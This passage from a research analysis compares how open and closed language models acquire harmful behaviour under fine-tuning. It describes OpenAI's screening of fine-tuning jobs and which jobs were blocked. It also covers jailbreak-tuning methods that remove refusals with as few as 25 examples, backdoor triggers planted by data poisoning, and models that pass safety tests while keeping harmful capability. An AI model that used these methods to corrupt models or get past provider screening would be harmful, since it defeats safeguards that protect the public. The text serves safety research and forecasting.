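OpenAI did not publish full details of its screening, so Bowen and colleagues inferred what they could from their own jobs and those of Pelrine and colleagues. They saw no special screening for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-4, a check of the training data could stop a job before training began. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, OpenAI also tested the finished model and disabled it if its answers broke the usage policy.

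OpenAI's public statements fit most of this. When it opened fine-tuning for GPT-4o, OpenAI said that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models. The exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo. At that model's launch, OpenAI said that all training data passed through its Moderation API, which flags harmful text, and a GPT-4-based check. Yet Qi et al. and Pelrine et al. each trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on openly harmful examples. The screening may have been lenient, or OpenAI may not have applied it consistently in 2023. Which explanation is right hardly affects how to read the results, because no GPT-3.5 Turbo job in this experiment is missing.

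Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, documents the same two stages. Its system checks the training data and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

A later OpenAI guide describes the test of the finished model in more detail. The test covers 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts, violence, sexual content, self-harm, hate and propaganda. Each category has a pass threshold, which the guide does not give. If too many of the model's answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. The guide describes the service after GPT-4.1 came out, so the 2024 test may have been different.

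None of the 13 categories is about insecure code. "Propaganda" covers praise or assistance for ideologies that violate OpenAI's policies, which would not obviously include hostile commentary on a president. If the 2024 test had similar categories, a model could have learned either behaviour thoroughly and still passed, as GPT-4o did with political bias. A finished job is therefore no evidence that the model learned nothing, and for the code flaw it is no evidence either way. Later work also found screening incomplete, and *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a fine-tuned model can appear benign in tests and still have dangerous capabilities.

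### Which jobs OpenAI blocked

OpenAI blocked none of the 30 jobs on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Bowen and colleagues report these outcomes for the other 30.

| Dataset | Model | 0% harmful | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers | GPT-4o mini | Model blocked | Model blocked | Model blocked | Model blocked | Model blocked |
| Harmful answers | GPT-4o | Finished | Model blocked | Model blocked | Model blocked | Model blocked |
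| Political bias | GPT-4o mini | Model blocked | Model blocked | Model blocked | Model blocked | Data blocked |
| Political bias | GPT-4o | Model blocked | Finished | Finished | Finished | Finished |
| Code flaw | GPT-4o mini | Finished | Finished | Finished | Finished | Finished |
| Code flaw | GPT-4o | Finished | Finished | Finished | Finished | Finished |

Half of the 30 jobs were blocked, 14 after training and one at the data check. The blocked jobs include all eight with poisoned harmful answers, the behaviour for which the open-model trend is strongest, and three with no harmful examples.

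Those three benign jobs are hard to explain. At a poisoning rate of zero, the harmful-answers and political-bias datasets both consist entirely of book passages for the model to continue, so four of the 30 jobs used book text alone. OpenAI blocked three of them. It allowed one of the two GPT-4o jobs and blocked the other, which used the political-bias dataset. Yet it allowed GPT-4o to train on that dataset with 25, 50, 75 or 100 hostile pieces about Biden mixed in, by which point the model's bias score was near the maximum.

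One possible reason for the blocks on benign jobs is that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as Qi and colleagues had shown on Alpaca and Dolly. There is some direct evidence of this in GPT-4o, whose refusal rate in one set of tests fell from 94.6 to 75.5 percent after training on book text alone, while its harmfulness score rose from 0.03 to 0.15. (These tests were part of the jailbreak-tuning experiments and seem to have included a jailbreak prompt with the questions, so the figures for plain questions could be lower.) But Bowen and colleagues found no such drop in GPT-4o mini on the same data, and GPT-4o mini was the model whose book-text jobs both failed. To measure this, they must have had a GPT-4o mini job on book text that finished in that set of experiments, so the same model and kind of data could lead to different outcomes.

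The books themselves may have caused the jobs to be blocked. They are fiction, and one sample passage in the paper describes a gunfight. A model trained to continue novels might answer a test prompt about violence with a violent scene, and "violence" is one of the categories in OpenAI's later guide. This would explain why all ten code jobs finished, including those on GPT-4o mini. A list of the failed categories would help decide between the two explanations, but the paper does not say whether OpenAI supplied one.

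The data check was also inconsistent. It rejected the political-bias dataset at the 2 percent rate for GPT-4o mini but accepted it for GPT-4o. Bowen and colleagues would have expected screening for GPT-4o, the more capable model, to be at least as strict.

OpenAI's screening may also vary by model and change over time, so two jobs may not have faced the same test. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a customer reports that a GPT-4.1 mini job passed the safety test, then failed it when repeated with the same data, seed and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer describes a dataset that worked for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 but was rejected as unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. Nobody has verified either account, but both fit the pattern in the 30 jobs.

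### Blocked jobs as missing data

A provider that blocks harmful models removes the runs with the highest scores, so the average of the remaining runs understates the harm the training does.

This also distorts the effect of size, as an invented example shows. Suppose a provider blocks every model that scores above 0.5, and two models would have the following scores without blocking.

| Harmful examples | Smaller model | Larger model |
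| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 75 | 0.40 | 0.60 (blocked) |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 (blocked) |

The true averages are 0.35 for the smaller model and 0.525 for the larger, a gap of 0.175. Leaving out the larger model's two blocked runs lowers its average to 0.375 and shrinks the gap to 0.025, so an outsider would conclude that size barely mattered. Using only the doses at which both models have scores gives a gap of 0.125, which is closer to the true gap but still too small.

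An analyst can avoid guessing the missing scores by calculating the gap twice, once with the lowest possible scores and once with the highest. How much this helps depends on the analyst's assumptions.

| Assumption about the two blocked runs | Larger model's average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (each score is between 0 and 1) | 0.19 to 0.69 | −0.16 to 0.34 |
| More harmful data never lowers the score (each is at least 0.45) | 0.41 to 0.69 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
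| The provider's threshold is known (each is above 0.5) | 0.44 to 0.69 | 0.09 to 0.34 |

Without any assumption, even the direction of the effect is unknown, but either of the two assumptions is enough to show that the larger model learned more.

Neither a known threshold nor the assumption about dose helps much with the real jobs. OpenAI's thresholds are secret, and they apply to failures in its own categories, so even a published threshold would not translate directly into a StrongREJECT score. The only harmful-answers job that GPT-4o finished had no harmful examples, so the dose assumption only sets the lower limit for the other four at whatever GPT-4o scored after training on book text. GPT-4o mini finished none of its harmful-answers jobs. The gap between the two models on harmful answers could therefore lie almost anywhere from −1 to 1. The open-model trend predicts a gap of about 0.145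 if GPT-4o is ten times as large as GPT-4o mini.

The political-bias jobs give a tighter limit. GPT-4o scored near the maximum at some of the highest rates, so GPT-4o mini could have scored the same or far lower there, but not much higher. This ceiling rules out a large reversal in the scores after training, but GPT-4o mini could still have changed more if it started from a lower score.

### What a block says about learning

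Benign jobs were also blocked, which weakens Bowen and colleagues' inference that the blocked models had learned harmful behaviour, much more for GPT-4o mini than for GPT-4o.

OpenAI blocked GPT-4o mini on all ten jobs that used book passages, whether the harmful share was zero or 2 percent and whether the harmful examples were dangerous answers or political commentary. Because jobs without harmful examples were blocked too, we can't use the blocks to judge the effect of those examples, and GPT-4o mini may have learned a great deal from them.

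For GPT-4o the outcome did depend on the data. OpenAI blocked all four jobs with harmful answers and none of the four with political commentary. If the blocks had nothing to do with the type of harmful example, four blocks among eight jobs would all fall on the same dataset only 2 times in 70, or about 3 percent of the time. So the harmful answers probably did change GPT-4o in a way that OpenAI's test picked up. (The calculation treats the jobs as independent. It was also prompted by the pattern it tests, which makes 3 percent somewhat too impressive.)

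GPT-4o would then need at most 25 harmful examples among 5,000 to fail OpenAI's test. GPT-4 scored only 0.05 after the same training, but OpenAI did not apply this test to GPT-4, and a strict one might have blocked a model with that score. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o learned faster. Some of the effect could also come from the book passages, since GPT-4o failed once on those alone.

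### GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are the natural pair for testing the slope of the open-model trend. OpenAI released them within a few months of each other under the GPT-4o name, and their snapshots are less than three weeks apart, so they are more likely to share safety training than any other pair of the four models. GPT-4o mini is presumably the smaller. Because some jobs were blocked, both models have scores at every poisoning rate only on the code-flaw dataset, which showed the weakest trend among the open models.

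The result on that dataset goes against the trend. At the 2 percent rate, GPT-4o mini learned a moderate amount of the behaviour and GPT-4o did not. Neither model seems to have learned much at the lower rates, so only one of the five rates gives a useful comparison.

That comparison could hardly have confirmed the trend in any case. Among the open models, the slope for the code flaw was 0.024. If the trend uses the natural logarithm of model size, a model ten times as large should score about 0.055 higher (95 percent interval −0.02 to 0.13) on a scale from −1 to 1. With 100 coding tasks, the worst-case margin of sampling error on the difference between two models is about ±0.28, five times the predicted effect. The smaller model's moderate advantage is more than the trend would suggest, but it comes from one run of each model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*,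 copies of the same small model that differed only in random seed varied in compliance by as much as nine percentage points.

OpenAI's default training settings may also differ between the two models. If GPT-4o mini trained with a higher learning rate, it could have learned a rare pattern that GPT-4o missed. Or the result could be real, and the GPT-4o family could be like Gemma 2, whose larger versions learned less. One moderate score at one poisoning rate isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

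### GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4

The older pair has no missing scores and shows the opposite pattern on political bias. GPT-4, presumably the larger model, came close to the maximum, while GPT-3.5 Turbo learned a significant but smaller bias. The regression on the open models gives a slope of 0.040 for this dataset, or about 0.09 for a tenfold increase in size, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.17. The direction matches, but the size of the gap is harder to judge because the paper prints no scores for this comparison and GPT-4 had little room to rise.

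These two models differ in more than size. The GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot is seven months newer than GPT-4's, and OpenAI may have trained them to handle political questions differently. GPT-4 also writes better, and specific and persuasive answers score higher, so it could have outscored GPT-3.5 Turbo even if their answers were equally slanted. With 50 questions, the worst-case margin on the difference is about ±0.39, though it would be smaller if nearly all of one model's answers scored close to 1.

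Comparing these two models on the other two datasets provides no further evidence. Both learned a moderate amount from the harmful answers, and the paper does not describe either as learning more. Neither model learned the code flaw.

| Dataset | GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers | No scores for poisoned jobs | Both moderate |
| Political bias | No score for GPT-4o mini | Larger model learned more |
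| Code flaw | Smaller model learned more, at one rate | Neither learned it |

Of the six possible comparisons, one supports the trend and one contradicts it. If size had no effect and each result were due to chance, two comparisons would split evenly half the time. The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 deserves slightly more weight, because the open-model trend was statistically significant for political bias but not for the code flaw. Even so, these runs give neither believers nor doubters of the trend a good reason to change their minds.

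Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4o mini could help to decide between size and capability as explanations, but the code flaw is also the only flaw for which both models have scores. GPT-4o mini learned it more than GPT-4 did, which neither explanation predicts. Both results against the trend depend on a single moderate score from GPT-4o mini, so the simplest reading is that this score needs repeating before anyone draws conclusions from it.

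## Jailbreak-tuning runs on GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

OpenAI blocked every GPT-4o job that contained harmful answers in the 2024 runs, so those runs could not show how much GPT-4o learns from such data. In July 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that training on 100 plain harmful examples raised GPT-4o's StrongREJECT score to about 0.35. Training on 100 examples with a jailbreak prompt added to each request raised it to 0.8 or more.

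The first method is raw harmful fine-tuning. The second is jailbreak-tuning, which teaches the model to comply whenever a particular jailbreak appears, so the attacker can add that jailbreak to later requests. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) had already reported one case of jailbreak-tuning on GPT-4o. Murphy and colleagues wanted to know whether that result was specific to that model and prompt.

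### Seven models and fifteen prompts

The main experiments cover GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. To save money, the researchers ran only some of the tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each standard job ran for three epochs with 100 harmful examples and a poisoning rate of 2 percent. A job on a closed model cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. GPT-4o mini then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 60 StrongREJECT questions.

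Murphy and colleagues tried 15 additions to the harmful requests, of four kinds.

| Kind | What the addition does |
| --- | --- |
| Backdoor | Acts as a trigger, with no bearing on safety or on the content of the answer |
| Style modulation | Asks for a harmless change of style |
| Mismatched generalisation | Asks for an answer in a cipher or a little-used language, which safety training may not have covered |
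| Competing objectives | Sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse |

They also tried the jailbreak prompts on untouched models and on models that had only had raw harmful fine-tuning. These controls tested whether a high score after jailbreak-tuning could come from the prompt alone, or from the prompt and ordinary harmful training acting separately. The prompts had limited effect on untouched models, and adding them after raw harmful fine-tuning gave only part of the effect of full jailbreak-tuning, so neither explanation holds.

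Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning was the strongest method and raised nearly every model's score to 0.8 or more. Style modulation raised GPT-4o's score to 0.7 or more, twice its score after raw harmful fine-tuning, although the style instructions are not jailbreaks on their own. Both gaps are far larger than the sampling error for 60 questions. At 95 percent confidence, competing objectives was the most effective method on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but it could only be placed in the top two on Claude 3 Haiku and the top three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

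The fine-tuned models mostly kept their general knowledge. On 570 MMLU questions, three of the four OpenAI models scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before it, but GPT-4.1 mini did worse after every kind of fine-tuning. Unlike models trained on other jailbreaks, those trained on mismatched generalisation often complied but scored poorly on quality, probably because they write worse in ciphers and little-used languages.

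It is unclear why jailbreak-tuning works so well. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an interim report on the same project, suggested that jailbreak-tuning concentrates training on one weak point in the model's safety, while raw harmful fine-tuning spreads the same amount of training widely. The final paper offers no complete explanation.

### The cost depends on the method

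The clearest evidence about how much training a model needs to acquire harmful behavior comes from GPT-4, which Murphy and colleagues trained on few enough harmful examples to keep its scores well below the maximum. These are its StrongREJECT scores after training on 5,000 examples, 25 of them harmful, using one prompt of each kind.

| Training method | 3 epochs | 4 epochs | 5 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
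| Raw harmful fine-tuning | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Backdoor | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Mismatched generalisation (cipher) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Competing objectives | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Style modulation | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

With raw harmful fine-tuning, even 100 examples did not bring GPT-4 to the level that style modulation reached with 25. At 100 examples and three epochs, the competing-objectives copy refused 60 percentage points less often than the raw copy, so the raw copy refused at least 60 percent of the requests and scored at most 0.40. If the threshold is 0.45, GPT-4 costs more than 100 examples by the raw method and at most 25 with style modulation. (The second figure is shaky, because a score of 0.46 barely passes and the sampling error is about ten times that margin.)

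The number of harmful examples a model needs in fine-tuning depends on both the model and the training method. GPT-4 needs more than 100 with one method but probably 100 or fewer with another.

The fine-tuning method can also affect the score much more than model size does. On GPT-4o, moving from raw harmful fine-tuning to competing objectives added at least 0.45 to the score. If the open-model trend uses the natural logarithm, it predicts an increase of 0.145 for a tenfold increase in size, so changing the method had about the same effect as a thousandfold increase.

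The regression on 24 open-weight models used raw harmful examples, so a forecast based on it will overestimate how many examples an attacker with a better method needs. Suppose the trend predicts that a large closed model needs 60 harmful examples to pass some threshold, and a jailbreak-tuned copy passes with 20. The forecast of 60 would be wrong as an estimate of what an attacker could do. The size trend may still be right, because larger models could need fewer examples than smaller ones under either method.

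The earlier equation for the score, a + b₁ log N + b₂ log p, shows how this can happen. Suppose a stronger method adds a constant Δ to the score at every size N and poisoning rate p. With natural logarithms, the rate needed for a given score is then multiplied by e^(−Δ/b₂). On GPT-4, competing objectives added 0.34 at 25 examples and five epochs. If b₂ is 0.20, one of the invented values used earlier, the required rate falls to about 18 percent of its former value. But the exponent relating the required rate to size is −b₁/b₂, which does not contain Δ and so stays the same.

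The advantage may not really be constant. These are the amounts that competing objectives added to GPT-4's score at four doses.

| Harmful examples in 5,000 | Added after 3 epochs | Added after 5 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 75 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

The advantage grows with the dose after three epochs but shows no clear pattern after five. These figures all come from one model, so they can't show whether larger models gain more from jailbreak-tuning than smaller ones. If larger models do gain more, jailbreak-tuning changes the slope as well as the level, and the old exponent no longer applies.

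A cost forecast also goes out of date as methods improve. Murphy and colleagues found that one of their competing-objectives prompts produced a significantly more harmful GPT-4 model than either of two covert fine-tuning attacks that Halawi and colleagues had published in 2024. Even a precisely measured cost is therefore best read as an upper limit on what the best method would cost.

Models also learn different behaviour depending on the method. When the researchers asked a jailbreak-tuned GPT-4 plain questions, without the jailbreak, the training had little effect on its answers. Pelrine and colleagues had found much the same for GPT-4 without their added text. Scores from jailbreak-tuned GPT models are therefore not comparable with those of open models tested on plain questions.

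### Scores that bunch at the ceiling

The closed models' scores are spread out after raw harmful fine-tuning but cluster near the maximum after competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning. Murphy and colleagues say they do not know why. Jailbreak-tuning may make the models equally compliant, but much of the clustering could come from the scale, because a model can't score above 1 even if it learned faster than the others.

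*Illusory Safety* shows how much such scores can hide. Four models ended above 0.80, although they had received very different amounts of harmful data.

| Model | Harmful examples |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B (open-weight, from DeepSeek) | 1,500 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5,000 |

The four models' similar scores don't show that they were equally easy to corrupt. Gemini 1.5 Pro could have needed fifty times as many examples as GPT-4o, or fewer, and still scored the same. High scores can also hide damage. One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 0.93 and refused only 1.7 percent of requests, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and was writing much worse.

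In open models too, jailbreak-tuning erased the small gap that plain harmful training had left between Qwen3 at 8 and at 32 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues also tested defences meant to make models harder to corrupt. Under a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data, one defence with tuned settings cut the score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, neither of the two tuned defences kept any model's score below 0.82. An experimenter who ran only the strong attack would have missed a large difference in how much the model resists.

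Some of the size effect that remains near the ceiling comes from how well the models write harmful answers and has little to do with how often they refuse. Across the malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3 averaged a score of 0.76 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.84 at 8 billion. The two models refused at nearly the same rate, 12 and 10 percent respectively. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

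Google's fine-tuning service provides the best evidence among closed models of how the poisoning rate affects the spread in scores, because it did not screen out harmful data. Murphy and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash at the standard 2 percent poisoning rate and again on only harmful examples. The higher rate raised the score of 1.5 Flash by around 50 percentage points and that of 2.0 Flash by only 10 to 20, depending on the jailbreak. The gap between the two models was therefore roughly 30 to 40 points smaller at 100 percent than at 2 percent.

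The researchers think 1.5 Flash gains more from extra data because it learns the behaviour more slowly, while 2.0 Flash was already close to the maximum. If they are right, comparisons between models under a strong method should use fewer harmful examples. The paper reports runs with fewer examples for GPT-4 and two small open models, but for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 it has only the 100-example runs, in which the strongest method leaves almost no differences to measure.

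The raw harmful runs are more useful here because they include two pairs, GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini, that could test the slope of the open-model trend. Murphy and colleagues plot these scores but give only one as a number, about 0.35 for GPT-4o. Even with exact scores, a predicted gap of 0.145 would be hard to detect, because with 60 questions per model the worst-case margin of error on the difference within a pair is about ±0.18 at 95 percent confidence.

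### Whether newer models are more vulnerable

Murphy and colleagues write that more recent models "appear" more vulnerable to these attacks in several cases. Their clearest example is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which learned far more than the older Gemini model from the same small amount of attack data. *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) describes a parallel in a different kind of fine-tuning. Models trained on insecure code began to express extreme and harmful views on unrelated subjects, and the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in earlier OpenAI models.

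This would support the trend in open models if the newer models were larger, but they may be smaller. Leading models generally grew between 2018 and 2023, but Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argues that the direction then reversed, and that leading models at the end of 2024 were about a tenth of the size of GPT-4. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* gives unofficial figures of about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and a reported 1.8 trillion for GPT-4.

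If these estimates are roughly right, GPT-4 is nine times as large as GPT-4o, and the trend predicts that it would score about 0.14 higher after the same training. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after three epochs on 100 raw harmful examples, so the prediction for GPT-4 is 0.49. Judging by its refusals, GPT-4 scored at most 0.40. That is below the prediction, but uncertainty in the slope alone gives the prediction a range of 0.40 to 0.57, and sampling error widens it further. The training also differed slightly, because GPT-4's score comes from the third epoch of what was evidently a five-epoch job.

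GPT-4 could have scored anywhere between 0 and 0.40, so GPT-4o may have been much more vulnerable. That would support the claim that newer models are more vulnerable and count against the claim that larger ones are, since GPT-4o is the newer and smaller of the two. It would fit a trend in capability better, because GPT-4o is somewhat more capable than GPT-4. Google has not published the sizes of the two Gemini models, so their result is not evidence for or against the size trend.

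The release date can't be treated as a cause because too much else changes between releases. A new model usually comes with different safety training, different default fine-tuning settings and more capability, and sometimes with stricter screening. CyberScoop reports that researchers at SplxAI spent four to five hours writing a system prompt that worked well on GPT-4.1, and that a customer who reused a GPT-4o prompt could introduce new vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 evidently responds to instructions differently from GPT-4o even before fine-tuning.

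Comparisons between companies are harder still. Amazon's service blocked the Claude 3 Haiku jobs that had no jailbreak in the training data, so Claude has no raw harmful score to compare with the others. The Claude jobs also used different harmless examples from the other models' jobs. When Murphy and colleagues swapped the harmless examples on four other models, GPT-4o mini generally became more harmful, while GPT-4o and the two Gemini Flash models generally became less harmful. A difference between Claude and GPT-4o could therefore come from the harmless examples alone.

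I would make a narrower claim than the paper's abstract does. Gemini 2.0 Flash was easier to corrupt than Gemini 1.5 Flash at a low dose, and there is no sign that companies had made newer models resistant to fine-tuning by 2025. A few pairs of models from two companies are not enough to show a trend over time.

### Small open models as a guide to methods

Forecasters might also use open models to predict which training method will be strongest on a closed one. Murphy and colleagues ran experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B that make it possible to check whether this works. They tested two competing-objectives prompts, one backdoor and raw harmful fine-tuning, with harmless data alone as a baseline. They used 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples among 5,000, with five learning rates, and scored the models after each of five epochs, which gives 100 combinations for each model and method.

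More harmful examples, higher learning rates and more epochs all tended to raise the scores. In the most damaging settings, ten harmful examples were enough to remove nearly all refusals. The methods differed at intermediate settings, but none did much when all three settings were low, and all reached about the same maximum when all three were high. As the settings increased, the two competing-objectives prompts produced harmful behavior first, and one of them usually did more harm than the other. The backdoor and raw harmful fine-tuning needed higher settings, and neither was consistently ahead of the other.

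These results suggest that a better method mainly makes the maximum easier to reach and does little to raise it. The averages that Hossain and colleagues report for 21 open models fit this. They trained entirely on harmful data and searched for the most damaging settings, and the averages for the different methods were nearly equal.

| Method | GPT-4o, 100 harmful examples | Average of 21 open models, all data harmful |
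| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw harmful fine-tuning | About 0.35 | 0.81 (LoRA), 0.82 (full) |
| Style modulation | 0.7 or more | 0.76 |
| Competing objectives | 0.8 or more | 0.84 |

Competing objectives ranks first on both sides of the table, and it was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 open models. Someone who had tested only small open models would therefore have correctly predicted the strongest attack on most closed models. GPT-4 is a partial exception, because style modulation beat competing objectives at 25 examples, though that comparison used only one prompt of each kind.

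The rest of the ranking did not carry over to the closed models. Style modulation doubled GPT-4o's score relative to raw harmful fine-tuning, but scored slightly below it on the open models. Backdoors raised scores fairly consistently on the closed models but only sometimes on Llama and Qwen. Murphy and colleagues suggest that this may depend on how strong the model is. The training settings could explain it equally well, since the ranking of backdoors and raw harmful fine-tuning changed between settings on the open models, and each closed model was tested at only one learning rate.

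### Prompt strength as a predictor

Murphy and colleagues found that jailbreaks that scored higher as prompts on an untouched model also tended to score higher in jailbreak-tuning. The correlation was positive on all the closed models in the main experiments, and it remained after the researchers removed the many prompts that scored zero on the untouched model. If this pattern holds up, a developer could screen hundreds of jailbreaks by prompting, without any training, and spend $50 a time fine-tuning with only the most promising.

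The researchers warn that there are few data points, particularly among prompts that work well without training. There are at most 15 prompts per model, of four kinds, so part of the correlation may only reflect that competing-objectives prompts do well in both settings. The correlation also fails for backdoors and style instructions, where a forecaster would most want a warning. These do almost nothing as prompts, so their prompt scores would suggest that adding them to the training data makes no difference. But on GPT-4 with 25 harmful examples, a style instruction raised the score from 0.03 to 0.46.

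## Experiments that gave open and closed models the same training data

Several research teams have fine-tuned open and closed models on the same data. None recorded a forecast first, but their results show whether the closed model behaved as the open ones would have suggested. It did in experiments that diluted harmful data with clean data, but it did the opposite after training on ordinary instructions. In experiments on emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely, the open models differ so much that almost any result for a closed model would be consistent with them.

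### The number of poisoned examples and their share

If the share of harmful examples decides whether an attack works, an attacker facing a dataset ten times as large needs ten times as many of them. If the number decides, the size of the dataset hardly matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number decides. (Souly also led the work on StrongREJECT.)

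They started with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge quantity of text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, by more than 50.

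The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The fine-tuning experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on a more harmful behaviour, complying with dangerous requests when a trigger phrase followed them. Each dataset combined ordinary instructions, poisoned examples that paired a harmful request and the trigger with a compliant answer, and an equal number of harmful requests that lacked the trigger and were answered with a refusal. Souly and colleagues varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each setting five times. The median success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, and the models still refused harmful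 requests that lacked the trigger.

A formula fitted to these runs shows how little the clean data mattered:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies the logarithm of n by 5/3, and about 3.4 extra poisoned examples offset this at any success rate. The formula came from a computer search over many candidates, and Souly and colleagues warn that others could fit about as well, so it summarizes the data but is a poor basis for extrapolation.

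They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and found the same pattern. They also taught it a harmless behaviour, answering in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80 percent with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The evidence from the German experiment is weaker because each setting had only one to three runs.

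GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the open models in two other ways. It needed more poisoned examples when the learning rate was lower, as Llama did. Further training on correct behaviour also weakened its German trigger. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30 percent. Similar training cut the rate almost to zero in Pythia 6.9B, an open model that had acquired a language-switching trigger during pretraining.

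### How a constant number fits with the size trend

In the 24-model regression, larger models learned more from the same harmful data. If that held for the pretraining runs, the 13-billion-parameter model should have needed fewer poisoned documents than the 600-million-parameter model. Souly and colleagues see no conflict, because the larger models were also trained on more clean text. The extra clean text could raise the number of poisoned documents needed by about as much as greater susceptibility lowered it.

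The two effects can cancel only if clean text weakens the attack, though, and their own results suggest that it does so very little. They trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well each time. If dilution has almost no effect, the size effect it cancels in these runs must also be small.

The exponent need not be zero. The team tried only three doses, and all four models needed more than 100 documents and at most 250. The true number could have fallen by as much as 60 percent from the smallest model to the largest without changing any outcome. Over that 22-fold range of sizes, a 60 percent fall means the number scales as model size to the power −0.3. The results rule out a much steeper fall, unless the clean text offset it. An exponent of −0.63, one of the invented values used earlier to convert scores into amounts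 of data, would have cut the number by 86 percent.

The behaviour being trained also matters. Writing gibberish takes no skill, and a model in pretraining has no refusals to unlearn. A larger model's score may rise more when it is trained to give harmful answers, because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to well-written answers and because the model's safety training may be easier to undo.

### What the GPT-3.5 Turbo runs leave untested

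The runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo test whether clean data dilutes poison in a closed model. They don't test the effect of size, because they involve only one closed model.

In the one comparison of levels, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more harmful examples than Llama 3.1 8B to reach a high success rate, which goes against the size trend if GPT-3.5 Turbo is the larger model. Souly and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this difference comes from the fine-tuning method, the learning rate or the size of the model. Qi and colleagues had earlier found that ten harmful examples did more damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo than to Llama 2.

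The learning rate alone could explain the difference. In the German experiment, raising OpenAI's learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number of examples needed for 80 percent success from 90 to 20, a 4.5-fold difference within one model. How the data was batched may also contribute. In further runs on Pythia, packing more poisoned examples into each batch raised the number needed, perhaps because the model then took fewer training steps on poisoned data. The Llama runs used batches of 32, compared with batches of one in the German runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

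Forecasts should state the dose as a number of harmful examples, because Bowen and colleagues' poisoning rate of 2 percent always meant 100 harmful examples. Someone applying their results to a GPT job with 50,000 examples should probably treat the 2 percent result as a prediction for 100 harmful examples, not for the 1,000 that would make up 2 percent of that job.

This works only if the other data are neutral. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the added refusals contradicted the harmful examples and prevented much of the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Souly and colleagues' datasets also contained refusals, but only for requests without the trigger, so the model could learn to refuse those requests and still comply when the trigger was present.

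### Alpaca and Dolly on three models

Open and closed models differ most clearly after training on data that nobody meant to be harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, researchers at Canada's National Research Council used the Alpaca and Dolly instruction datasets. They removed safety-related questions, cut Alpaca to the size of Dolly, and trained two small open models and GPT-4o mini on the datasets. They gave each model the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and measured the share it fulfilled.

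| | Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | 14,624 | 14,624 |
| Method | LoRA | Undisclosed |
| Batch size | 64 | 32 |
| Versions tested | After each of 5 epochs | After epochs 3, 4 and 5 |
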